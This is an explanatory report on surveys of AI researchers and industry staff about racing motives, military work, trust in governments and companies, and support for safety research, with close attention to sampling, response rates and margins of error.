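# Surveys of AI researchers and AI company staff on competition, defence work and motives

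## The people surveyed and the questions asked

Over the past decade, researchers and policy institutes have surveyed and interviewed the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) about how fast the technology should advance, what harm it might do, and whether they would work on it for the military. Much of this material bears on whether developers who hurry are trying to keep their country ahead of a rival country, beat another company to customers and investors, or be the first to do something remarkable.

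Executives and politicians often speak for AI developers. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, both say that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries such as the United States developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) before authoritarian countries such as China. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended an AGI program modelled on the Manhattan Project. The US government's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

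Other observers think this account of the rivalry is wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of China racing America to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, as an opposing view, a passage that says the real race is among companies with headquarters mostly in the United States. One argument can also involve both kinds of rivalry. OpenAI has opposed rules on the use of copyrighted material by saying that they would damage American prospects against China, and such rules would presumably also cost OpenAI money.

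All of this concerns governments, companies and their leaders. A research scientist at OpenAI may share Altman's reasons or have quite different ones, and the only ways to find out are to ask her or watch what she does.

### Three motives for speed

The geopolitical motive is the wish for one's own country or its allies to lead a rival country in AI. The commercial motive is the wish for revenue, investment or market share for one's company, or pay for oneself. The prestige motive is the wish to be recognised, as a person, team or company, for being first or best.

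An engineer at an American AI company might have three reasons to cancel a weekend away and get a model ready for release. She has read that a Chinese laboratory is about to publish something comparable, and she wants the United States to stay ahead. Her shares in the company will be worth more if the launch comes before the next round of investment. She would also like her old classmates at competing firms to see her name on the paper. She might still cancel if any one of these reasons were missing. If a survey asked why she cancelled, she could truthfully give any of the three, and she might well give the one that sounds best. Survey researchers call this social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others will approve of.

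One way to distinguish an employee's motives is to ask what news would make her worry less about a competitor. If the competitor turned out to be in Seattle and not Shanghai, her geopolitical motive would disappear, but her commercial motive and her wish to be first would remain. If her shares would pay the same whenever the model came out, her commercial motive would disappear. A Chinese competitor can trigger all three motives at once, because it threatens her country's lead, her company's sales and her own claim to be first. A survey question that mentions only China therefore cannot show which motive she is acting on.

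Race pressure is separate from the three motives. It is the feeling that one must develop AI faster than one would like because a rival might get there first. An engineer who enjoys the pace may have all three motives and feel no race pressure, while a colleague with none of them may feel a lot of it because a manager set the deadline with a competitor in mind.

### Whose opinions these are

Conference authors are people whom survey researchers contact because they published a paper at a leading AI conference, whoever employs them. They can include professors, doctoral students and company scientists. The longest series of surveys of conference authors comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the 2023 round, for which the team wrote to people who had published in the previous year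 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the journal JMLR.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed a broader group for *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They contacted people who had posted preprints, which are papers put online without waiting for a journal, and so reached scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. Respondents came from 92 countries, with 25% in the United States and 8% in China.

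AI professionals are people with AI skills who work in industry, whether or not they work on the most advanced models. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) found theirs through LinkedIn for *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* They searched for profiles listing at least one of seven skills, such as machine learning or computer vision, in the six American metropolitan areas with the most such people, then drew names at random from companies there. Their institute, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, studies technology and national security. RAND, an American policy research organisation, surveyed people further from the core of AI for *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*. They were software engineers and other technical staff at Silicon Valley corporations and defence contractors,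 and graduates of top-ranked computer science departments.

Frontier lab staff work at the companies that train the most capable models. They are the people closest to any race between companies, and the smallest group in the literature. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) counts xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as frontier labs. Seven of its 25 interviewees worked at one of the five, and four more had done so before.

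Outside experts are forecasters, policy scholars and nonprofit staff who study AI but do not necessarily build it. They may know more than an engineer about Chinese industrial policy, but they cannot report from experience what a launch deadline at a frontier lab is like.

One group's answers are a poor guide to another's because the groups differ in ways directly relevant to motive. A doctoral student in Toronto has no shares in OpenAI, and a professor in Beijing may take "the rival country" to mean the United States. Frontier lab staff are also a selected group, since the companies choose whom to hire and people who dislike the pace can leave or choose not to apply.

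*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is a study of the audience at a Harvard event. The organisers adapted a question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers about the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% among the researchers and in the 40–60% band among the audience before the event. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains part of the gap, but the Harvard question also had slightly different wording, offered ranges where the original took any number, and was asked more than two years later.

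### Terms for reading the results

A sampling frame is the list from which survey researchers pick the people they invite, such as a register of voters. O'Donovan and colleagues found no such list for AI researchers, so they made one. They extracted 165,226 authors from 43,325 articles in four AI-related sections of a preprint repository, then invited 99,516 of them at random. A frame made from publications will miss engineers whose employers keep their work secret.

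Field and colleagues recruited their 25 participants without a sampling frame. They found seven by searching the literature, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and snowball sampling, in which participants suggest others. They asked for suggestions of people who might disagree, which helps with variety. Even so, a result such as "17 of 25" describes only those 25 people and cannot be used to estimate a proportion for the profession.

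The response rate is the share of people invited who answered, and it depends on what counts as answering. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started their questionnaire. The 5,318 who finished it were 5.3% of those invited, and the 4,260 whose answers were analysed were 4.3%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its own methods gives a rate of 4% for the same survey and 15% for AI Impacts' 2023 round, which invited about 20,000 people. Published figures for the defence survey by Aiken and colleagues differ more seriously. The original report gives 160 responses from about 4,000 invitations, or 4%, in spring 2020. A later comparison by CSET dates the survey to 2019 and gives 164 responses and a rate of 1.4%, which would mean nearly 12,000 invitations. The original report is the better guide because it describes its procedure step by step.

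The margin of error is how far a result might differ from the true figure because of chance alone in who was sampled. For a share near one half in a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin in percentage points is about 98 divided by the square root of the number of people who answered the particular question. That is roughly 2 points either way for 2,778 respondents and 8 points for 160. Aiken and colleagues asked whether concerns about working with the United States Department of Defense (DOD) had ever affected people's decisions about where to work, and 72 people replied, so the margin there is nearly 12 points.

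A survey's margin of error does not account for nonresponse bias, which arises when the people who answer hold different views from those who don't. A restaurant that relies on comment cards, for example, hears mostly from delighted and furious customers, however many cards it prints. A low response rate makes this bias possible but doesn't prove that it occurred. A 4% response can still give a fair picture if people ignore the email because they are busy, whatever they think of the Pentagon. Aiken and colleagues checked that their respondents resembled the wider group in location, employer size and type of work, but acknowledged that they could not check for differences in attitude.

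A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a change in wording, order or context. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents how likely a milestone was by a given year, and the other half in which year it would reach a given likelihood. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the first group gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 34 years, and the second group within 17. Vague wording can also cause problems. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the scenarios did not make clear what the imagined AI could do. Questions about rivalry can be vague too, since "staying ahead of China" might mean having better weapons, richer companies or more cited papers.

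Researchers can also run survey experiments, in which they randomly give respondents different versions of a question or scenario. Any difference in the answers beyond what chance would produce must then come from the difference between versions. Aiken and colleagues described an imaginary DOD contract on which the respondent's employer might bid. Some people read about machine learning to predict extreme weather for disaster relief and others about augmented-reality headsets for soldiers, with each project described as either purely American or involving allies. A fifth group read about back-office administration. This design isolates the effect of a project's purpose on willingness to work on it, but with only 19 to 27 people in each group, it can detect only large effects.

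All of these methods collect stated preferences, which are what people say they want or would do, rather than revealed preferences, which are inferred from their actual choices. The two can differ. Many shoppers who tell an interviewer that they would pay more for free-range eggs buy the cheap ones. CSET's later comparison describes the question about willingness to take on DOD projects as a measure of behaviour, in contrast to RAND's question about comfort with them. Willingness is closer to action than comfort is, but saying that one would work on an imaginary contract is still a stated preference. Actual choices can also be hard to interpret. A researcher who moves from Google to Anthropic shows that she prefers the new job as a whole, including its salary, colleagues, location and whatever the company stands for.

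### The main studies

| Study | Fieldwork | Population | Respondents | Response rate | Matters asked about directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, four rounds | 2016, 2022, 2023, 2024 | Conference authors | 352; 738; 2,778; 1,580 | 15% in 2023 | Race pressure in part, through the preferred speed of progress (2023) |
| Aiken and colleagues | March–May 2020 | AI professionals in six US metropolitan areas | 160 | 4% | Defence work; single items on choice of employer and on foreign threats |
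| RAND | December 2020–April 2021 | Software engineers and technical staff | 1,178 | 1.1% | Defence work; national rivalry in part, through threats to the US |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Preprint authors worldwide | 4,260 analysed | 7.6% as reported | None of the four; risks, benefits and worries |
| Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | Researchers at frontier labs, in universities and elsewhere | 25 interviews | 14% (182 invited) | Race pressure in part, through questions on whether companies will release or withhold models |

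The respondent numbers for the AI Impacts rounds come from the project's own list, which now includes *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, its report on the 2024 round. The RAND dates come from ExecutiveGov (2022), a news site that covers US government contracting.

Most of these studies cover one or two of the four topics, and several do so only indirectly. The 2024 version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* includes a 2023 AI Impacts question on whether faster or slower progress would be better. The question does not mention a rival, so people who want AI to slow down would give the same answer whether they feel unable to slow down or feel no pressure at all. RAND's questions about Russia and China concern how dangerous those countries are, but an engineer can think China is dangerous without wanting to race it.

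Aiken and colleagues came closest to comparing the three motives. They listed civic duty and funding among the possible benefits of a DOD project, and low prestige among the drawbacks. But these were reasons for taking or refusing a defence contract, which may have little to do with a person's reasons for hurrying. Their question about employers was narrower still. It covered only whether concerns about the DOD had affected where people worked, and left out pay, colleagues and all other reasons for taking a job.

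## The AI Impacts surveys of conference authors

In 2024, 1,580 conference authors took part in the latest AI Impacts survey. Katja Grace wrote on the AI Impacts blog in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", and the project has since published them. Their subtitle describes respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which cannot be right, because its own list shows 2,778 respondents for 2023.

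Those headline findings concern when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. The answers most directly relevant to racing come from the 2023 round. Grace and colleagues asked conference authors how fast they would like AI to progress, how much priority society should give to safety research, and how much concern eleven possible harms deserved, including authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. They published the results with those of the 2022 round in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025.

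### Invitations, payment and response

According to Grace, the paper on the first round, held in 2016, was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. Almost all the questions in the 2023 round are identical to those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so answers can be compared over time.

In the summer of 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. It could contact only half because it shared the address list with another survey team. Of those contacted, 738 people (17%) responded, and about a quarter of them did not finish the survey.

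For the 2023 survey, the team collected about 21,800 names from papers published the previous year at five conferences and in one journal, and found email addresses for 20,066. The team emailed them, but 1,607 of the emails bounced. The 2,778 people who responded were 15% of the remaining 18,459, or 14% of all 20,066, and nearly all of them finished the survey. Most recipients had nine days to answer and received four reminders.

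In a pilot, the team offered one group $50 or a charity donation of the same value, and another group nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group.

Besides raising the number of responses, the $50 payment probably drew in people without strong opinions about the future of AI, who would otherwise have had little reason to fill in a questionnaire about it. The invitations also described the subject vaguely, so that people with strong views would not be the only ones to open the link. Both measures seem to have worked fairly well, since only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI might become smarter than people, and only 10.3% about its social effects. Grace and colleagues also found that most demographic groups responded at similar rates.

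The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years. To keep the survey short, the team gave each person only part of the questionnaire, so 1,329 people answered the question about safety research and 1,345 rated the harms.

### How fast respondents wanted AI to progress

In 2023 the team asked which speed of worldwide AI progress over the following five years would leave respondents "most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. Respondents answered as follows.

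| Preferred rate | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding, and they leave out 29 people who chose "other". In total, 35% wanted slower progress than in 2023 and 39% wanted faster. If about 1,300 people answered, as with the safety question, the margin of error on the gap between these shares would be nearly 5 points, so it is not clear which group was larger. The difference at the extremes is much clearer, since three times as many people chose "much faster" as "much slower". But 80% chose the current speed or one step either side of it.

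When the team asked people to compare the first and second halves of their time in their area of AI, 60% said progress had been faster in the second half and 17% said it had been faster in the first. Respondents who were happy with the "current speed" in October 2023 were therefore probably happy with a pace that most of those surveyed thought had already increased.

Respondents were to imagine that all projects slowed down or sped up together, so a laboratory that slowed down would not have to worry about being overtaken. If they followed this instruction, people who chose "faster" could not have been hoping that their own side would pull ahead.

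They most likely made this choice because they expected AI to do a lot of good and wanted it sooner. In the same survey, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. That suggests a motive for speed other than geopolitics, profit or prestige. An engineer who believes AI will find cures for diseases has a reason to hurry even if she has no rivals.

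The condition is not quite neutral, because slower progress leaves competitors in the same order but lengthens the leader's lead time. Suppose an American company is a year ahead of a Chinese one. If both work at half speed, the Chinese company will need two years to reach the American company's current position, and if both double their speed it will need six months. An American respondent with a strong geopolitical motive might therefore choose "slower", although few respondents are likely to have worked this out.

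### Wanting less speed and working at full speed

A researcher at a frontier lab might tick "somewhat slower" on a survey and still work until midnight the next day to start a training run. Race pressure would explain her behaviour well. She would like everyone to slow down but does not expect them to, so she keeps going.

To show that this is happening, one would need to know that she wants a slower pace, that she works at a faster one, and that a rival is the reason. The 2023 survey covers only the first point. It has no data on her working hours, her employer's deadlines, or why she puts up with them.

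A researcher might simply think that her own effort makes no difference. Answers to another question in the 2023 round, which Grace and colleagues describe in the January 2024 version of the article, support this reading. The team asked how much AI progress would have suffered over the past decade if only half as much of each of five inputs had been available: researcher effort, the fall in computing costs, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have hurt most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have hurt least. Many answered exactly 0% or 100%, so the team suspected that some had misunderstood the question. Still, a researcher who believes that computing costs matter more than researchers' effort has little reason to think that AI would advance more slowly if she worked less.

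She may also simply need the salary or enjoy the work. She may work on safety and be hurrying to make the overall pace less dangerous. If she is a doctoral student and not a frontier lab employee, her deadline is probably for a conference or a thesis and has little to do with the industry's pace.

People who chose "faster" can also feel race pressure. A developer might want AI to advance quickly and still resent having to release a model before testing is complete because another company is about to launch. The share of researchers who feel pressed by rivals could therefore be higher or lower than the 35% who wanted slower progress.

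The question is also about humanity's future, which people can judge separately from their own interests. A founder with a large shareholding could honestly answer that slower progress would be better for humanity while hoping, for her own sake, that it speeds up.

It would have helped a great deal if Grace and colleagues had also asked the same people which speed they would prefer if only their own company, or only their own country, changed its pace. Rivals matter to anyone who would slow down together with everyone else but not alone. By naming an American company as the rival in one version and a Chinese company in another, the team could also have begun to separate commercial rivalry from national rivalry. They already gave random groups different versions of many questions, so they could easily have done this.

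### The priority of safety research

People who worry about an AI race often fear that competitors will neglect safety to save time. In each round, the team asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with how much it does now. It defined this as research that mainly aims to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than improve their capabilities.

In 2016, 49% of respondents wanted society to give it more priority. The share rose to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Only 167 people answered this question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, so the margins of error are roughly 8 and 6 points. The 19-point increase between those two surveys is too large to put down to chance, but the two-point rise in 2023 could easily be chance.

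Support for more safety research is the broadest agreement in the survey on any matter close to racing. If the people who answered the safety question held much the same views on pace as the rest, only 35% of them wanted slower progress, so at least half of those who wanted more safety research were content with the current pace or wanted a faster one. Many conference authors evidently think that society could spend more on safety without slowing down.

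Respondents could also support more safety research and leave it to others, since it is easier to say what society should do than to change one's own work. The team described a concern raised by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and asked about the problem's importance, its difficulty and the value of working on it today. In 2023, 41% called it very important and another 13% placed it among the most important problems in the field. More than half thought it harder than other AI problems, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Russell's concern is only one part of safety research, so this last result does not contradict support for more safety research overall.

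### Concern about authoritarian control

Company leaders often justify moving quickly by the fear that authoritarian governments will get powerful AI first. Respondents share some of that fear. In 2023, 73% said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their population deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Only two of the other ten scenarios scored higher: false information such as deepfakes (86%) and the manipulation of public opinion (79%). Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses also scored 73%, and worsening economic inequality scored 71%.

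The 73% figure does not measure support for a race with China. The scenario concerns what rulers do to their own people and names no country, so an American respondent might have had Beijing, Moscow or a future government in Washington in mind. A national lead would not necessarily prevent the harm, because a government can buy or copy AI that another country developed first. People who agree about the danger might also want different remedies, such as democracies moving as fast as possible, everyone slowing down, or tighter controls on selling surveillance technology.

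The team also points out that "concern" is ambiguous, since a scenario can deserve concern because it is likely, disastrous, or both. Someone who thinks AI-assisted repression is already common and someone who thinks it improbable but terrible might have chosen the same answer.

None of the eleven scenarios describes a race between companies or countries. Respondents could add a harm of their own, but only 115 of the 1,345 did. This is weak evidence that the others had no further worries, because most people filling in a long list do not add to it.

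### Region and employer

Grace and colleagues found that in 2023, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected AI to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than respondents from all other regions combined. In each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents with Asian degrees expected this significantly sooner than those with North American degrees.

This could matter for racing, since a prize may seem more urgent when it seems close. But people's forecasts don't establish what they want, and where they studied doesn't establish their nationality or where they work. Someone who studied in Beijing or Bangalore may now work for a company in California. The difference may have more to do with what people learned or read as students than with any wish for a particular country to win.

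The main text of the article gives the preferred rate of progress only for the whole sample, without separating Asian from American respondents or universities from companies. Separating universities from companies would be especially useful, because an industry researcher who wants slower progress is in a much more awkward position than a professor who wants the same. Readers cannot infer from the combined shares in the table what frontier lab staff would prefer.

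### Questions missing from the published results

Grace and colleagues report no questions on why respondents chose their work, whether rivals make them hurry, which country leads in AI, whether they would take a defence contract, or what would make them change employer. The earlier surveys are unlikely to cover these topics either, since the questionnaire changed little from round to round.

The question about the five inputs comes closest to covering what affects the speed of AI progress. Respondents judged that all five, including funding, had contributed substantially to progress. But competition was not one of the inputs, and funding can reflect different motives, such as a government's fear of China or an investor's hope of getting rich.

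The team also asked 671 people how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform humans at every task. Some 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". Views of colleagues matter in any race because how fast people feel they must go depends on what they expect others to do. The team did not ask a similar question about pace, which would have shown whether the people who want to slow down realise that about a third of their field agrees with them. If they don't, they may feel alone in their view and keep quiet about it.

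### AI progress since the 2023 fieldwork

The respondents answered in October 2023, and AI has changed a great deal since then. As a group, they gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. They expected it to be feasible for AI to replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper in 12 years and to research and write one in 19 years. The team defined a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to.

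Three years later, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) concludes from public evidence that these companies are close to handing AI the entire execution of AI research, including writing most of the research code and preparing training data. By November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour. These figures do not show that AI can write whole papers unaided, because executing research does not include choosing what to study, but the 2023 respondents plainly expected slower progress.

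Other groups also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts by several groups against 18 months of progress. Experienced forecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and most of those who overestimated it were company leaders, who did so only slightly.

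The 27% who chose "current speed" in 2023 were endorsing the speed of 2023, and the same people might regard today's speed as "somewhat faster" or "much faster" than they wanted. Some may now welcome it, while others may have moved towards slowing down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That survey asked a different group a different question, so its result cannot be used to measure how far the 2023 respondents have moved.

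## What AI researchers say about the United States, China and national rivalry

None of the questions Grace and colleagues report from their 2023 survey names a rival country. In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed conference authors about the United States and China by name, as reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They asked how much respondents trusted particular governments, armed forces and companies to handle advanced AI, how much the competition between the two countries mattered, and whether researchers should work for their own country's military.

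The team emailed 3,030 people in September and October 2019. Some had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and the rest had published there in 2015 and had answered the first AI Impacts survey. Of these, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire, which took a median of 17 minutes. One respondent in ten won a $250 gift card.

The team used public information to compare the respondents with a random sample of 446 people who had not replied. Respondents were more likely to be doctoral students (33% against 20%) and to work in universities (80% against 68%), and their work had been cited less. The two groups were similar in where they had studied and worked. The survey therefore overrepresents junior academics, although 35% of respondents worked in industry, some of whom also held a university post.

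About 54% of respondents worked in North America, 33% in Europe and 12% in Asia. But 39% had taken their first degree in Asia, which means many of them had since moved to the West. Very few worked in China.

### Trust in governments, armed forces and companies

Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how much they would trust an organisation to act in the public's best interests if it could strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI. The scale was 0 (no trust at all), 1 (not too much), 2 (a fair amount) and 3 (a great deal). Each person rated five organisations drawn at random, so most averages come from 100 to 130 answers and have a margin of error of about 0.15 either way. The team compared these averages with a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, which had asked in slightly different words about confidence in organisations to develop or manage AI.

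| Organisation | Conference authors, 2019 | US public, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific associations | 2.12 | 1.35 |
| An intergovernmental research body like CERN | 2.08 | 1.30 |
| European Union | 1.98 | not asked |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | not asked by name |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| US military (researchers in the US only) | 0.73 | 1.56 |
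| Tencent | 0.69 | not asked |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Alibaba | 0.57 | not asked |
| Baidu | 0.50 | not asked |
| Chinese government | 0.38 | not asked |
| Chinese military (researchers in the US only) | 0.30 | not asked |

Researchers working in the United States trusted the American government more than the Chinese government (1.11 to 0.45) and the American military more than the Chinese military (0.73 to 0.30). Both gaps were statistically significant. They are compatible with a geopolitical motive, since a researcher who distrusts the American government may still prefer that the United States lead China in AI, though without much enthusiasm. The researchers' average score for the American military was below "not too much trust" and less than half the American public's score.

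The same researchers rated their trust in the United Nations at 1.77 and in the European Union at 1.91. Many would apparently prefer an international body to either national government as the controller of advanced AI, but the survey did not ask them to make that choice. Respondents were asked to assume that each organisation had the power to shape AI, not whether the United Nations could ever get it. Zhang and colleagues observe that the most trusted bodies currently play a relatively small part in developing AI. Bodies with little power have had few chances to lose people's trust.

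A company's nationality does not fully explain how much conference authors trusted it. They trusted the three Chinese companies less than Google, Microsoft, Apple or Amazon, but trusted Facebook about as much as Alibaba. An engineer who wanted to keep AI out of untrustworthy hands might have been thinking of Facebook as much as any Chinese company.

Some scores differed greatly depending on where respondents had taken their first degree, while others did not differ at all. The numbers in brackets show how many people gave each answer.

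| Organisation | First degree in the US | First degree in China |
|---|---|---|
| US government | 1.08 (23) | 1.00 (19) |
| Chinese government | 0.14 (27) | 1.30 (14) |
| US military | 0.92 (17) | 0.56 (15) |
| Chinese military | 0.27 (24) | 1.01 (16) |
| United Nations | 1.73 (22) | 1.85 (19) |
| Google | 1.41 (32) | 1.71 (17) |
| Tencent | 0.54 (23) | 1.59 (17) |

Respondents with American degrees and those with Chinese degrees trusted the American government about equally but disagreed sharply about the Chinese government. Those with American degrees trusted the American government far more than the Chinese one. Those with Chinese degrees gave the Chinese government a slightly higher score than the American one, but with 14 and 19 answers, the margin of error is about half a point, which is larger than the difference. Respondents with Chinese degrees also trusted Western technology companies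 more than Chinese ones, by about 0.27 points, compared with 0.71 among those with American degrees.

The right-hand column does not represent the view from China. The team asked only people doing research in the United States or China to rate the two militaries. Of the 66 who rated the Chinese military, 60 worked in the United States and six in China. Most of the others who had studied in China had presumably chosen to build careers abroad, and people who do so may well trust Western institutions more than those who stay.

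### How much the competition mattered

The team also asked how important it was for "tech companies and governments to carefully manage" each of 13 issues over the next ten years, again on a scale from 0 to 3. Conference authors gave "reducing risks from US-China competition over AI" 1.77, the lowest score on the list. The other twelve issues scored between 2.18 and 2.59.

The American public gave the same issue 2.52. The gap between the two groups may overstate their disagreement, because the public hardly distinguished between the 13 issues, rating them all between 2.47 and 2.62. Researchers' ratings varied more, and they singled out competition with China as less important.

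Their reasons are much harder to establish. Zhang and colleagues suggest that respondents may have thought the risks real but doubted that companies and governments could manage them. Others may have thought that politicians exaggerated the rivalry. An American who badly wanted her country to win might also have given a low score, because the item was about making the competition less risky, which she might have seen as a distraction from winning it. The same score could therefore have come from people with a strong geopolitical motive or with none.

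Respondents gave 2.47 to developing treaties against the misuse of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and fire at targets without further human instruction. Such a treaty would need rival powers to agree. Researchers who thought it important therefore had some concern for relations between states, and may have found the phrase "US-China competition" too vague or too political.

People with European degrees rated the competition 1.59 on average, those with American degrees 1.90 and those with Chinese degrees 2.26. Only 17 people had Chinese degrees, and the difference between the American and Chinese averages could be due to chance. Researchers in industry averaged 1.64 and academics 1.82, a difference that could also be due to chance. The survey therefore found no evidence that company researchers worried more about the rivalry than professors did, but only 40 company researchers answered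 this question, and the survey had no separate category for frontier labs.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios separately, including an AI arms race. The 2019 questionnaire used a single rating of importance, so a respondent who thought such a race improbable but disastrous could not record both judgements.

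### Weapons, surveillance and logistics

The questions on military work covered three projects for the country where the respondent did research: lethal autonomous weapons for its armed forces, surveillance technology for its intelligence agencies, and algorithms to organise its military storage and transport. Each respondent considered two of these, chosen at random, and said whether they supported or opposed researchers in that country working on each.

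| Project | Oppose | Neither | Support | Would sign a petition | Would resign or threaten to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 74% | 14% | 7% | 45% | 31% |
| Surveillance | 41% | 26% | 28% | 25% | 11% |
| Logistics | 14% | 36% | 44% | 7% | 2% |

The remaining respondents did not know or gave no answer. Between 281 and 306 people considered each project, so the margins of error on the first three columns are at most about 6 percentage points.

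Among these conference authors, supporters of military logistics work outnumbered opponents three to one, even though the question mentioned transporting weapons as well as food. They objected to machines that decide whom to shoot, and were divided on helping intelligence agencies. Zhang and colleagues note that Aiken and colleagues found a similar pattern among American AI professionals, who objected most to battlefield uses.

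The survey asked only people who opposed a project what they would do if their own organisation took it on. The last two columns of the table give their answers as a share of everyone who had considered the project, which counts everyone else as unwilling to act. Among the 225 opponents of autonomous weapons who answered, 75% would avoid the project themselves, 69% would complain to a superior, 42% would resign or threaten to resign, 40% would join a public protest, and about 1% would do nothing.

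These are stated preferences, and much of the sample risked little by stating them. A professor whose department is unlikely ever to build a weapon gives up nothing by saying she would leave if it did. The answer "resign or threaten to resign" also covers two different acts, since an employee can threaten to resign and keep her salary.

Respondents also gave their views on Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, which used computer vision to support DOD operations. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's involvement in 2018, and Google then decided not to renew the contract. In the survey, 59% supported that decision, 9% opposed it and 23% did neither. Those more tolerant of research on autonomous weapons tended to be less pleased that Google had withdrawn.

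None of these questions covered national rivalry or included information about what other countries were building. A person who opposes autonomous weapons might change her mind on hearing that China was about to deploy them, which would be a military form of race pressure. A survey experiment could have tested this by telling a random half of respondents that a rival was developing the same system.

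### What 65 and 43 people can show

Zhang and colleagues scored answers on military work from −2 ("strongly oppose") through 0 ("neither") to 2 ("strongly support"). On surveillance, respondents with American first degrees averaged −0.34 and those with Chinese first degrees averaged 0.21. Both averages are close to "neither", so they don't establish that researchers from the two countries stand on opposite sides of the question.

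The figures support much less than that. The American average comes from 65 people and the Chinese from 43. Their standard errors, which measure how much an average would typically vary from one random sample to another, are 0.14 and 0.20. A range of about two standard errors on either side of the average will contain the true figure in roughly 95% of samples. That range runs from about −0.6 to −0.1 for the American group and from about −0.2 to 0.6 for the Chinese group. The American group was mildly opposed, while the Chinese group might have been mildly in favour, neutral or slightly opposed.

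The gap between them is 0.55 points, with a margin of error of about 0.48, so the true gap could be anything from almost nothing to a full step on the scale, such as from "neither" to "somewhat support". If this were the only comparison, the gap would be just large enough to be statistically significant. But comparing three projects gives three chances of finding a difference by luck, and after the usual correction for this, the gap falls slightly short.

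Answers about the other two projects do not show a simple national contrast either. Respondents with Chinese degrees opposed autonomous weapons less strongly, averaging −0.89 against −1.24, but they were also less supportive of military logistics, at 0.38 against 0.77. Respondents with European degrees were the most opposed to surveillance, at −0.52. If a larger sample confirmed the pattern, the main finding might be that surveillance troubles people who studied in Europe or the United States more than it troubles those who studied in China. Ratings of the importance of preventing surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties fit this pattern, averaging 2.81 out of 3 among respondents with European degrees, 2.50 among those with American degrees and 2.10 among those with Chinese degrees.

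Even a solid difference would be hard to interpret, because the question was about the country where each person worked. Someone who had studied in Shanghai and moved to California was giving an opinion on surveillance for American intelligence agencies. If she supported it, that would be poor evidence of loyalty to Beijing. Her answer might reflect what she had got used to as a student, a wish to seem a good guest in her new country, or a view of surveillance unrelated to nations.

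### Sharing research that a rival could use

People who want their country to stay ahead have a reason to keep research secret, so views on openness offer an indirect clue to motive. Zhang and colleagues asked how freely researchers should share different parts of their work. About 84% of respondents said researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model, which others could run for themselves.

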